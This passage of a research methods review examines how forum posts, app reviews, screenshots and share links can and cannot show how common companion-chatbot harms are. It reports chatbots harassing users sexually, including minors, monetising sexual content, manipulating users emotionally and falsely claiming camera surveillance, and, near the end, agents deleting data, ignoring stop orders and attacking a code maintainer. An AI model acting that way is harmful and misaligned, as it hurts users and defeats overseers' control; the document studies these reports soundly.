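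Manipulation was the hardest category to detect. None of the 20 models, including GPT-4o, had a precision above 75%. If GPT-4o was no more precise in the earlier study, at least 91 of the 365 excerpts it labeled as manipulation there could be something else. It may also have missed covert manipulation, so the true share could be above or below 3.5%.

The benchmark probably makes the models look better than they are. One person labeled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing what the models had predicted. The benchmark also includes only conversations that several models had flagged, so it doesn't measure how much harm models miss elsewhere. Newer models did not do clearly better. GPT-4o, from 2024, had the highest overall accuracy, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

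### What Replika reviews reveal about harassment

Reviews usually lack the chatbot's exact words, but they show whether its behaviour was unwanted, which is part of the definition of harassment. A screenshot of a sexual message doesn't show this unless the user objects in the conversation or the post. Ren and colleagues grouped sexual conversations that users enjoyed with unwanted ones, so their finding that about 48% of the benchmark was sexual is weak evidence about harassment.

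In their study of Replika reviews on Google Play, Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed the collection in four steps.

| Step | Reviews removed | Reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| English reviews, September 2017 to October 2023 | | 154,315 |
| Keep reviews of 6 to 68 tokens | 51,730 | 102,585 |
| Keep reviews with negative sentiment | 67,480 | 35,105 |
| Keep reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo flags as harassment | 34,065 | 1,040 |
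| Keep reviews that human readers confirm | 240 | 800 |

The length limit removed short reviews because they lacked context and long ones because they cost more to classify. The sentiment filter was meant to isolate complaints, but it could also remove mixed reviews, such as one from a user who loves the app but wishes it would stop flirting. The first two filters removed 119,210 reviews before anyone looked for harassment.

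Human readers rejected 240 of the 1,040 reviews that the model flagged, so its precision was 77%. Nobody checked the 34,065 reviews that the model did not flag, so its recall is unknown. Recall would be 96% if one in 1,000 of those unchecked reviews described harassment (about 34 missed complaints), and 70% if one in 100 did (about 341).

The researchers had tested the model on 500 reviews, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. That score seems to include the agreement between two human readers, which was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.994. If so, the model's agreement with either person was only about 0.70. GPT-4 did somewhat better, but the researchers chose the older model because it was cheaper.

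Of the 800 confirmed reviews, 317 (40%) were too vague to show what had happened. The others describe several recurring problems. In 177 reviews (22%), Replika kept making sexual advances after the user objected, sometimes by answering "no" or "stop" several times. Another 85 reviews (11%) describe safety features that failed. Users downvoted sexual messages without effect, and one person said Replika still flirted with them after they set the relationship to "brother".

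In 93 reviews (12%), users complained that Replika used sexual content to sell subscriptions. Several described receiving a blurred, apparently sexual picture, then an offer to unlock it for a fee. One got such an offer by the seventh message. The accounts are more believable because separate reviewers reported the same unusual sequence. As further evidence, Facebook's public ad library listed Replika in summer 2024 as the payer for ads that promoted flirting and provocative selfies.

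Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, and one was in elementary school. Some users reported that Replika continued sexual role-play after they told it they were underage. Another code covers 111 reviews, but it combines worries about minors with worries about privacy, so it can't be used to count complaints about children.

The privacy complaints show the need to separate what a chatbot wrote from what a reviewer concluded. Some reviewers reported that Replika claimed to be watching them through their camera, and a few concluded that employees were spying on them. The researchers think the chatbot probably made up its claims. If so, the reviews are good evidence that Replika frightened people with false statements, but not that anyone was watching.

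### Manipulation by newer companions

Both Replika studies end in 2023, when the models behind Replika were far weaker than current ones. In one excerpt, a parent told Replika that their daughter was being bullied, and it replied with a remark about Monday and going back to work. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a more fluent chatbot may be better at manipulation.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, all of whom had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. The participants used companion apps and general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

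One person told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. A woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she came to think that a companion might need company more than its user does. A third user concluded that hers "probably really did love me". People who believe that a companion loves or needs them have little reason to post a complaint about manipulation, and the researchers learned of these exchanges only by asking about the relationships and reading the messages.

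The most alarming case involved a Character.AI companion that insulted a woman, objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to leave. Another user had based the companion on a fictional character with a mental illness, so the threat, though harmful, is weak evidence that Character.AI designed its chatbots to keep users this way. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly on Reddit and contacted some people because they had posted about their experiences, so their participants overlap with the population forum studies cover. Their sample of 16 people is also too small to show how common any tactic is.

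Other recent work supports parts of this. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), the most widespread harm users reported was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content they hadn't asked for. One person had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the five most popular companion apps directly in *Playing Games with My Heart*. All five had substantial dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices that benefit the company, such as paying or staying longer. Researchers can also test companions' replies themselves by saying goodbye, as in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

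Researchers still disagree about which messages count as manipulation. Chen and Hiniker describe constant follow-up questions as a way of coaxing users to keep talking. Chu, Wu and colleagues (*When Chatbots Accommodate*, 2026) treat follow-up questions to distressed users as useful, because they may interrupt a harmful line of thought. Both can be right, since "What happened next?" may help someone who is upset but impose on someone who has just said goodnight. A codebook therefore needs to consider what the user was trying to do, and a count of questions alone can't show how manipulative a chatbot is.

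### Faked and cropped screenshots

Anyone with an image editor can change the words in a screenshot. It is even easier to tell a chatbot exactly what to write and then crop out the instruction. The chatbot did write the text shown, but the screenshot gives a false impression of how it behaves.

A few fakes matter little when many people report the same thing. If a tenth of the 1,678 excerpts showing sexual misconduct were fake, about 1,510 would remain. Fakes matter much more when a rare and dramatic claim rests on two or three images. Researchers can check such a claim by looking for the same behaviour in posts by unconnected users from the same period, reading the comments for signs of a joke, or asking the poster for the rest of the conversation. They can also try to reproduce the reply, although a failure proves little if the company has since updated the model.

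Honest users also crop screenshots, because they post the part that surprised them. Conversations in Ren and colleagues' benchmark average seven messages, while half of the donated Replika transcripts that Chu and colleagues analysed have 30 or more turns. A short excerpt can make a chatbot look like the instigator when the user raised the subject ten messages earlier. It can also hide slow manipulation, in which each message seems harmless but the chatbot steadily discourages the user from seeing friends.

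Researchers can reduce errors from cropped conversations by adding a "can't tell" option when they code who started an exchange. If 300 of 1,000 harmful excerpts show the chatbot starting it, 200 show the user starting it and 500 don't show the beginning, the chatbot's share is between 30% and 80%. Leaving out the unclear cases would give 60%, but that assumes people crop both kinds of conversation equally often.

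### Provoked chatbots and role-play

Some users try to make a chatbot misbehave. In a popular challenge on r/replika, people gave their Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. Some reported that it killed people or hurt animals in the scene. These posts show what Replika could be led to write, but the number of posts depends on how popular the challenge was. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,036 instances of antisocial behaviour but don't report how many came from challenges like this.

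Provoked replies can still be evidence of a real problem. A chatbot that agrees with a user who praises Himmler as a test will probably also agree with a user who means it. Ren and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the user raises a harmful topic and the chatbot follows or escalates it. That definition is reasonable for testing a product's safeguards, but studies of what happens to ordinary users need to count provoked and unprovoked cases separately.

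Role-play is harder to separate out because it is a normal use of companion chatbots. Most of the physical aggression in the study by Zhang and colleagues occurred in role-play, which Replika users often mark with asterisks around an action. Language models can mislabel role-play as aggression. In one conversation from the benchmark, a user played the victim of a kidnapping while Replika's character panicked and then slipped away. The human reader judged it harmless, but some of the models labeled it physical aggression.

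Removing all role-play would discard too much evidence of harassment. Chu and colleagues started with 553 transcripts donated by users, and removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. They kept 47 of 57 Replika transcripts but only 98 of 496 from Character.AI. These exclusions made sense for a study of how chatbots respond to people's real troubles, but in a study of harassment they would leave out the setting in which much of the harassment takes place. In 23 of the Google Play reviews, users complained about role-play that had become disturbing or sexual.

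A more useful test is whether the user wanted what happened in the scene. A codebook could count an excerpt as harassment if the user objects and the chatbot continues, or if the chatbot brings sex into a scene that had none, and exclude scenes that the user helped to build and continued willingly. Some excerpts will be unclear on their own, because "stop" may be a line of dialogue and a user who plays along may be uncomfortable. Coders can often tell from the accompanying post, where people usually mention whether a scene amused or upset them.

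### What public share links add

Some chatbots let users publish a conversation at a public web address. Because the company hosts the page, a shared conversation is much harder to fake than a screenshot. It also keeps the messages in order, including what the user typed before a shocking reply.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 publicly shared conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, whose addresses were found through the Internet Archive. ChatGPT and Grok pages include the time of each message, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages identify the model version. Researchers can use this information to connect a harmful reply to a particular release, which is rarely possible with a cropped screenshot.

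The collection also shows why the user's side of a conversation matters. On all five services, conversations in which users wrote more toxic messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Users may have provoked the chatbots, or toxic replies may have made users angry. The order of the messages can help show which happened in a particular conversation.

Share links still reflect only what people choose to make public. People may be especially reluctant to publish a whole conversation that contains sexual or personal messages, when a screenshot would let them hide most of it. A shared page also covers only one conversation, so it can't show how a relationship developed over months. The collection has no conversations from companion apps, so it can't replace screenshots from r/replika. Links are most useful when a forum post about a general assistant includes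 one, because a researcher can then read the whole exchange and check the poster's account against it.

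## Who posts, who is missing, and how common a harm is

In studies of Reddit, the share of posts that mention harm or other problems with chatbots varies widely. In a community for people with AI partners, 71% of popular posts mention no harm. Among posts about using AI for mental health, 51% mention risks or limitations. Both figures can be correct, because the studies drew on different writers and counted different things, but neither estimates how common harm is.

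### Four studies and what they counted

In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit with more than 27,000 members. Reddit's interface gave them only the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They used a language model to classify each post, and its classifications matched those of a second model only moderately well.

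In this corpus, 9.5% of posts mentioned dependence, 4.6% confusion about what was real, 4.3% avoidance of relationships with people, and 1.7% suicidal thoughts. The classifier marked the harm question as relevant to 90% of posts. Posts that mentioned no harm made up 71% of the corpus, which leaves about 19% that mentioned at least one. A clear net benefit to the writer's life appeared in 25.4% of posts and a clear net harm in 3.0%. Most of the others gave no basis for judging either.

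A post that doesn't mention harm doesn't show that the writer is doing well. About a fifth of the posts shared pictures, often of the writer with a companion, and another sixth introduced a companion to the community. People rarely discuss their problems in such posts. The paper's overview also describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes everyone who didn't mention a human partner.

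*Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) began with 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities, such as r/Anxiety and r/CPTSD. Most had nothing to do with AI. Removing duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones left 3,530,486. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 6,206 posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support, and dropping advertisements and irrelevant posts brought the total to 5,126. Of these, 2,637 mentioned risks or limitations.

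Those 2,637 posts are 51% of the final corpus but 0.07% of the 3.5 million cleaned posts. The 51% describes people who were already discussing AI, and the 0.07% mostly reflects how rarely AI comes up in mental health communities. Neither figure includes members who used AI for support without writing about it.

"Risks or limitations" is also much broader than harm, since it includes worries about privacy and wrong answers. In 1,521 of the 5,126 posts, people were asking for advice or for other people's experiences. Only 1,120 posts were negative about AI overall, while 1,782 were positive, so at least 1,517 of the posts that mentioned a risk or limitation were not classified as negative.

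In the paper's totals, 639 posts described AI as worse than therapy, 478 as complementary and 163 as better. Three quarters of the posts made no comparison. Drexel University's summary, *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, can give a rosier impression by stating that, for nearly all uses, more people described AI as complementary to human therapists than as better or worse.

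*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* uses 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction, which the researchers chose because both communities focus on harm. They used language models to assign each post one main theme. Difficulties with self-regulation, including dependence, relapse and attempts to cope, were the main theme of 38.57% of posts. Dependence and the displacement of human relationships were the main theme of 14.85%.

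That share may be low because the corpus includes posts from r/AIDangers, which is mostly about threats to society, such as job losses and human extinction, as well as posts from a community about chatbot addiction. The paper doesn't report how many posts came from each community. The counts in its table of themes add up to only 1,185 posts, and it doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,243. If none of those were about self-regulation, that theme's share of the whole corpus would be 18.8%.

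*Frictionless Love* draws on seven communities, chosen from 70 candidates, that had at least 6,000 members and in which people described their own interactions with AI companions. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions from 248,830 posts, so at most 3.3% of the posts contributed to the results. The model then listed 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms. One interaction could produce several entries of both kinds, so the similar totals don't show that companions hurt people about as often as they help them. In one example, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The model recorded the enjoyment as a benefit and the distraction as a harm.

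| Study | Communities | What the researchers counted | Harm or risk | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | One, for people with AI partners | 1,506 top-ranked posts | About 19% mention a harm | 9.5% |
| Aghakhani and Rezapour | 47, for mental health | 5,126 posts about AI for support | 51% mention a risk or limitation | 14.1% |
| *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* | Two, about AI dangers and chatbot addiction | 1,185 posts with a main theme | 38.57% are about self-regulation | 14.85% |
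| *Frictionless Love* | Seven, for AI companions and chatbots | 8,207 interactions | 10,852 harms | No overall figure |

The two figures of about 14% for dependence measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the independent studies agree. One covers worries about dependence, including other people's, and the other covers posts whose main subject is dependence. Aghakhani and Rezapour also don't make clear in their main text whether the 14.1% is a share of all posts or only of those that mention a risk. If it is the latter, the share of all posts is about 7%.

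### A model of who posts

A simple model shows how far the share of posts can be from the prevalence. Let *h* be the share of users who have suffered a harm, *a* the chance that a harmed user posts, and *b* the chance that an unharmed user posts. If everyone who posts does so once, and every harmed writer mentions the harm, then:

share of posts reporting harm = *ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users and has harmed 2% of them. If 5% of the 2,000 harmed users post, they write 100 posts. If 0.5% of the other 98,000 post, they write 490. The share of posts reporting harm is 100 / 590, or about 17%, which is more than eight times the true prevalence.

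If the two chances are swapped, as might happen in a community where people celebrate their companions, the harmed users write 10 posts and the others write 4,900, so the share is 0.2%. Researchers studying the two communities could get shares that differ by a factor of more than 80 for the same chatbot and the same users, even if they all read the posts correctly.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the share with a harm divided by the share without it:

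odds among posts = odds among users × (*a* / *b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. If both groups became ten times as likely to post, the corpus would be ten times as large and the share would still be 17%. A large corpus therefore reduces random error but not this bias. For the 51% found by Aghakhani and Rezapour, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, which doesn't include bias from who chose to write.

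The model can also be used in reverse, to estimate how common a harm is from the share of posts that mention it. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 9.5% of posts mention dependence, and the table below shows how common dependence would be under different assumptions about who posts.

| Dependent users compared with others | Implied share of users who are dependent |
|---|---|
| 10 times as likely to post | 1.0% |
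| 3 times as likely | 3.4% |
| Equally likely | 9.5% |
| One third as likely | 24% |
| One tenth as likely | 51% |

We can't tell from the posts which row is right. Even this range is too narrow, because the model assumes that every dependent writer mentions dependence. If half of the 100 harmed writers in the earlier example had posted a picture instead of describing their trouble, the share reporting harm would have fallen from 17% to 8.5%.

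To appear in a corpus, someone has to use Reddit, decide to write, avoid removal by moderators, and sometimes get enough votes. The chance of appearing is the product of the chances at each step, and each step can favour harmed or unharmed users. If harmed users are four times as likely to write, but their posts are half as likely to survive moderation and half as likely to get enough votes, these effects cancel out (4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1). The corpus would then match the population by luck, and the researchers would have no way of knowing.

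### Who uses Reddit

The polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and found that 25% use Reddit. Use varies widely by age and education.

| US adults | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 40% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 35% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |
| High school education or less | 12% |
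| Some college | 27% |
| College graduates | 36% |

A retired person who talks to a chatbot all day because they live alone is therefore much less likely to appear in a Reddit corpus than a graduate in their twenties with the same habit. Reddit use also rises with income, from 16% of people in households earning less than $30,000 a year to 36% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. If chatbots harm poorer or older people in particular ways, such as through the cost of subscriptions, researchers could easily miss it.

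These figures describe the whole site, including people who only read, and a single subreddit can be very different. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no information on the age or sex of the people who posted on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Men use Reddit slightly more than women, but this doesn't show whether men wrote most of those posts.

Communities also differ in which products they discuss. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 36.7% of posts mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI, 2.6% Character.AI and 1.6% Replika. The researchers suggest that members may value the more capable general assistants, or that Replika's users gather on r/replika instead. The second explanation alone could produce a gap like this, so the figures can't be used to compare how often people fall in love with each product.

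Reddit had 130.3 million daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, a number that had stopped growing (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Reddit credited machine translation, then available in 30 languages, with much of its growth in new visitors outside the United States. Translation helps a Brazilian user read about other people's experiences, but an English keyword search will still miss a post that the user writes in Portuguese. Aghakhani and Rezapour and *Frictionless Love* both limit their analysis to English and list this as a weakness.

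### Teenagers and age limits

Pew's survey covers only adults, so it can't show how many teenagers use Reddit. Age limits make that number harder to determine. Australia began barring under-16s from Reddit and other large platforms in December 2025, and Anderson (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* that more Americans support a similar ban than oppose one. There seems to be no published measurement of how such limits have changed the number of teenagers who post about chatbots.

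A fall in the number of posts that state a teenager's age would not show that teenagers are posting less, because they may just be mentioning their age less often. If teenagers write 1,000 relevant posts in a year and 30% of them mention the writer's age, researchers will find 300. If a new law leads the same teenagers to hide their age, so that only 10% of their 1,000 posts mention it, the count will fall by two thirds, to 100.

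Researchers could get a better answer by surveying teenagers before and after a limit takes effect, in the country that adopts it and in a similar country that doesn't. They would have to ask about posting as well as reading, because a teenager without an account may still be able to read public posts.

### People who stay silent and people who leave

Shame can keep people from posting. In the mental health corpus, Aghakhani and Rezapour found writers who called their own use of AI pathetic or embarrassing, even when it had helped them. Many new members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that they had read the community's posts for a long time before they dared to join in. Pseudonyms reduce this problem, but nobody knows how many people still stay silent and are therefore missing from the evidence.

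Severe harm can also prevent a person from posting about it, for example because they are in hospital or have died by suicide. Someone who believes a chatbot is revealing secret truths may post about them without describing a problem. In these cases researchers depend on accounts from parents, partners and friends, who often don't know what the chatbot wrote. The share of posts that describe the most serious harms is therefore probably a poor guide to how common those harms are.

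People also leave online communities. About a third of US adults have done so, most often because they lost interest (Gottfried, 2026, *About a Third of Americans Have Left an Online Community*). Younger adults are more likely to leave. Someone who gets bored with a companion chatbot after a week has little reason to post about it, as does someone who quits after a bad experience and wants to forget it. The absence of bored users makes harm look more common than it is among everyone who tried the product, while the absence of users who had bad experiences makes it look rarer.

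People who stay for a long time are overrepresented in any snapshot of a community. Suppose 100 people join each month, of whom 80 leave after one month and 20 stay for a year. Once membership is steady, the community has 80 short-term members and 240 long-term ones (20 × 12). Long-term members then make up 75% of the community but 20% of those who join.

*My Boyfriend is AI* reports that the writer had used a companion for more than six months in 29.9% of posts and was a new user in 5.0%, and concludes that these relationships last. The posts show that some relationships last but can't show that most do, because people whose relationships ended early had less time and less reason to post. The same problem affects the finding that people planned to continue in 25.8% of posts and intended to cut down or quit in 0.7%.

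### Moderation, votes and prolific writers

The rules of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI affect which harms can appear there. The community admits only adults and restricts who may post. It also bans discussion of whether AI is conscious, because moderators found that it derailed the community. A member who is convinced their companion is conscious would break this rule by explaining why. Confusion about what is real, which 4.6% of posts mention, may therefore be more common than that figure suggests, even among the community's own members.

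Hostile outsiders have a similar effect. One member complained that harassment was driving people away from this community and others like it. Members also have good reason to keep their doubts to themselves if strangers mock every account of trouble as proof that AI relationships are sick. Only 1.9% of the posts warned others about risks, which could mean that members see few risks or that they prefer to discuss them in private.

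Voting also affects which posts researchers study. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had only top-ranked posts. *Frictionless Love* limited its r/CharacterAI sample to posts whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by at least about 25, but set no such limit for the other six communities. Suppose a community has 900 cheerful posts and 100 about harm. If 30% of the cheerful posts and 10% of the posts about harm reach the threshold, 270 and 10 remain, and the share about harm falls from 10% to 3.6%.

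Votes can also favour complaints. After an unpopular update, an angry post may rise to the top because thousands of users share the annoyance, while an account of lost sleep gets few votes. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a moderators' thread encouraged members to upvote one another's pictures, which may help explain why pictures were the largest category among the top posts. Researchers who have the full set of posts, which archives often provide, can measure this effect by coding a random sample as well as the popular posts. *Frictionless Love* collected 4,160 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI up to October 2025, nearly three times as many as the earlier study had.

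As with the Replika screenshots, a few prolific writers can dominate a corpus. If 99 people write one post each and one enthusiast writes 50, the enthusiast accounts for about a third of the 149 posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues kept a pseudonymous identifier for each writer, but described shares of posts as shares of users. Counting each account once, or drawing one post at random from each, would correct most of this error, though someone who used a new account for every embarrassing post would still be counted as several people.

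### Posts written by AI

Language models can now write convincing posts, and companion users may want their companion to speak for itself. One new member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had the companion write its own introduction. The community tries to limit AI-written posts by requiring posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written, but we can't tell from the rule how many AI-written posts still get through.

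AI-written text affects a study differently depending on who is behind it. A developer may use a bot to praise an app, like the paid reviews in app stores. Aghakhani and Rezapour removed promotional posts for this reason; together with irrelevant posts, these made up 1,080 posts, or 17% of their collection. Someone else may invent a dramatic story to gain votes. But a person who struggles to write in English may ask a chatbot to improve a true account of their dependence. An AI companion may also generate a first-person post about fearing deletion, which a classifier could mistake for the user's distress.

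A program that detects AI-written text can't tell true reports from invented ones, because it analyzes how a post is written, not whether the events happened. Discarding everything it flags would remove some true reports, perhaps especially those from people who use chatbots heavily. Better clues that a report is invented include the same user posting the story in several communities, links to a product, and a writer who never answers questions in the comments. None of these is proof, since a distressed person may also post twice and never reply.

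Researchers who can't tell which posts are fake can still calculate how much the fakes could change their results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts report harm and the researchers think that up to 100 posts may be fake. The share of genuine posts that report harm is lowest if all 100 fakes report harm (200 / 900, or 22%) and highest if none do (300 / 900, or 33%). If a conclusion holds at both percentages, the researchers don't need to identify the fakes to reach it.

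### Reducing the bias

Studying several communities helps if researchers report the results separately. In *Frictionless Love*, r/replika supplied 155,025 of the 248,830 posts (62%), while r/MyBoyfriendIsAI supplied 1.7% and r/therapyGPT 0.3%. A pooled percentage would mostly describe r/replika. If the same harm appears, with similar details, among people who love their companions, people trying to quit and people in a general chatbot community, one community's culture is unlikely to explain it.

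The researchers also need to apply the same definitions everywhere. The four studies at the start of this section can't be averaged because they counted different things (harms, risks, main themes and interactions). Someone could learn more about the effect of community by coding 300 random posts from each community in those studies with one codebook than by comparing the published percentages.

Comparison groups can remove some of the bias. Suppose one chatbot has harmed 4% of its users and another 2%, and that harmed users of both are ten times as likely to post as other users. The shares of posts reporting harm will be 29% and 17%. Both greatly overestimate the share of users harmed, but the comparison correctly identifies the worse product, and the odds ratio is the same among posts as among users. This works only if the ratio of harmed users' posting rate to other users' posting rate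 is the same for both products. If news coverage makes harmed users of the safer product 25 times as likely to post as its other users, its share rises to 34% and it appears more harmful than the other product.

*Frictionless Love* reports signs of disruption to daily life in 25% of interactions with a companion acting as a coach and 17% of those with one acting as a friend. Coaching may disrupt people's lives more, but the difference could also come from who posts. People whose AI coach simply helps them exercise may have no reason to visit a companion community, whereas people who enjoy an AI friend do. Contented users of coaches would then be missing from the corpus, which would make coaches look more disruptive than they are.

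A survey of a known population avoids the biggest weakness of forum data, because the researchers choose whom to ask. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a survey for which a polling firm wrote to 18,800 households from the US Postal Service's list of home addresses. People could answer online, on paper or by phone, and 5,022 did. The firm then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the adult population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. A similar survey could ask chatbot users, including those who have never visited a forum, about lost sleep or failed attempts to stop.

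Surveys also have selection problems. The response rate in that survey was 29%, and people in serious trouble may be less likely to answer. Recruitment methods also affect results. The Pew survey found that 26% of US adults used Reddit in 2025, while Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the figure at 45% in the same year. The 19-point gap is far larger than Verasight's stated margin of error of 3.1 points. Verasight recruited people partly through text messages and online advertising, which may bring in heavier internet users.

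The question asked and the age group surveyed can matter just as much. Drexel University mentions a survey that found almost half of American adults had used AI for mental health purposes in the past year, and related research that found one in eight young adults had turned to it for mental health advice. A survey of harm would need careful definitions too, since "Do you feel attached to a chatbot?" and "Have you tried to stop and failed?" would give very different numbers.

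In principle, researchers could also measure the selection itself by surveying people about whether they have suffered a harm and whether they have posted about a chatbot, then estimating *a* and *b* from the answers. To get a useful estimate, they would have to survey a very large number of people or recruit chatbot users specifically. Of 5,000 adults, perhaps 1,000 use chatbots regularly. If 2% of those users have suffered a harm and 5% of the harmed have posted, the survey would find 20 harmed users, of whom about one had posted.

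Weighting posts by age or sex is much less useful than weighting survey responses. Most people who post on Reddit don't state their age or sex. Even if they did, giving more weight to the few older people who post would not show whether they are like older people who don't.

Researchers won't find people who never post, however many communities they include, and they can't work out the ratio of *a* to *b* from posts alone. The most honest way to report prevalence is as a range, like the one in the table for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, with the assumption behind each value. If the range runs from 1% to 51%, readers can see that the posts don't establish how common the harm is. Companies can examine conversations from all their users, so they don't have to guess who posts, although their estimates have other weaknesses.

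### What a biased sample can still prove

Selection changes how often a harm appears in a corpus, but it can't create a true case. In the model, if *h* is zero, the share of true reports is zero whatever the values of *a* and *b*. One true account of someone who lost a job because they could not stop talking to a chatbot shows that this harm can happen, even if the researcher looked for it in r/ChatbotAddiction.

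A classifier can create false cases, though. If it wrongly flags 1% of posts that don't report a harm, it will flag about 50 posts in a set of 5,000 even if none of them reports the harm, so researchers still have to read the posts it flags.

Confirmed cases also give a minimum number of people affected. About 143 of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts, or 9.5%, mention dependence. If researchers checked them and found 100 different people describing their own dependence, then at least 100 people had experienced it, regardless of who else was missing. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to open an investigation. Some members also reported benefits, such as tapering off alcohol with a companion's help or getting through a crisis.

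Failing to find a harm is much weaker evidence. In the example where harmed users seldom post, 2% of users have suffered a harm but only 0.2% of posts report it. A researcher who read 1,000 of those posts would expect to find two reports and would have about a 13% chance of finding none.

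## Judging whether a harm is growing and what caused it

A rising number of complaints about a chatbot doesn't show that it is becoming more harmful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. Forum research adds a fourth, the share of reports that the researchers' search finds. The count is the product of all four:

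reports found = amount of use × harm per use × share reported × share found

Suppose a companion chatbot harms the same share of its users this year as last year, but it has 50% more users, press coverage has doubled the chance that a harmed user posts, and researchers have added search terms that find 20% more of the relevant posts. The number of reports of harm they find would still rise by a factor of 1.5 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6.

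Press coverage can also change the words people use. Someone who would once have written "I can't stop talking to him" may write "AI addiction" after reading the phrase in a newspaper, so a search for "addict" finds a post it would previously have missed. Counts can also be too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tracks AI incidents for insurers, warns that individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, so a flat count could hide a growing problem.

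One way to help separate these explanations is to compare the posts about the harm with a second count from the same platform and dates. Changes in membership and publicity should affect both counts in the same way, but the harm should not affect the second. If posts about dependence rise from 100 to 300 a month while posts about billing problems rise from 200 to 400, a larger and more talkative community could explain a doubling, which leaves a 1.5-fold increase unexplained. The comparison fails if something else changes the second count, such as a price increase that leads to more billing complaints. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further and corrects incident counts with estimates of use, a model of the delay between an event and its report, and Google search data as a measure of public attention.

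### Deception and disobedience reported on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used two comparison series to study reports of AI systems deceiving or disobeying their users. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy research organisation. They define "scheming" as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers don't want. They also counted open disobedience, and concealment alone, as "scheming-related". Many of their cases involve AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email, but researchers could use the same method to study trends in posts about companion chatbots.

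The researchers collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation.

| Stage | What remained | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 reports | 5.4% |
| Scoring by Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 credible reports | 0.5% |
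| Merging reports of the same event | 698 incidents | 78% |

The researchers instructed the model to keep borderline posts during screening but to be conservative when scoring. Claude scored each report from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those with at least 5. A score of 5 required clear evidence and behaviour better explained by scheming than by ordinary error, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful.

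Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter model could have excluded most of the incidents. Plotting the 182 incidents with higher scores separately would show whether the trend depends on the cut-off. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. He described the episode on his own blog, so a screenshot isn't the only evidence.

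Merging duplicates took three steps. A program first grouped 895 posts into 809 clusters by similar wording. It then merged clusters about the same product and type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they fell within 60 days and shared some wording, which left 690. A final review of every cluster with three or more posts raised the total to 698. The paper describes this review as manual, although its software section lists Claude Opus 4.6 for the task.

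The largest group had 112 posts about one event, in which an agent called OpenClaw cleared out a user's inbox and ignored orders to stop. If those posts had not been merged, that event would have made up an eighth of the count. But the review counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, even though two describe the same deleted database and two the same wiped codebase. The database deletion also seems to be one Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. A few mistakes like these barely affect a total of 698, but they show that an old story can be counted as a new incident when someone posts about it again.

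To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts and nine language models rate 52 posts. They measured agreement with a weighted version of kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their combined score at 0.77, the highest of the nine models. Claude's figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts both to choose the best model and to report its score.

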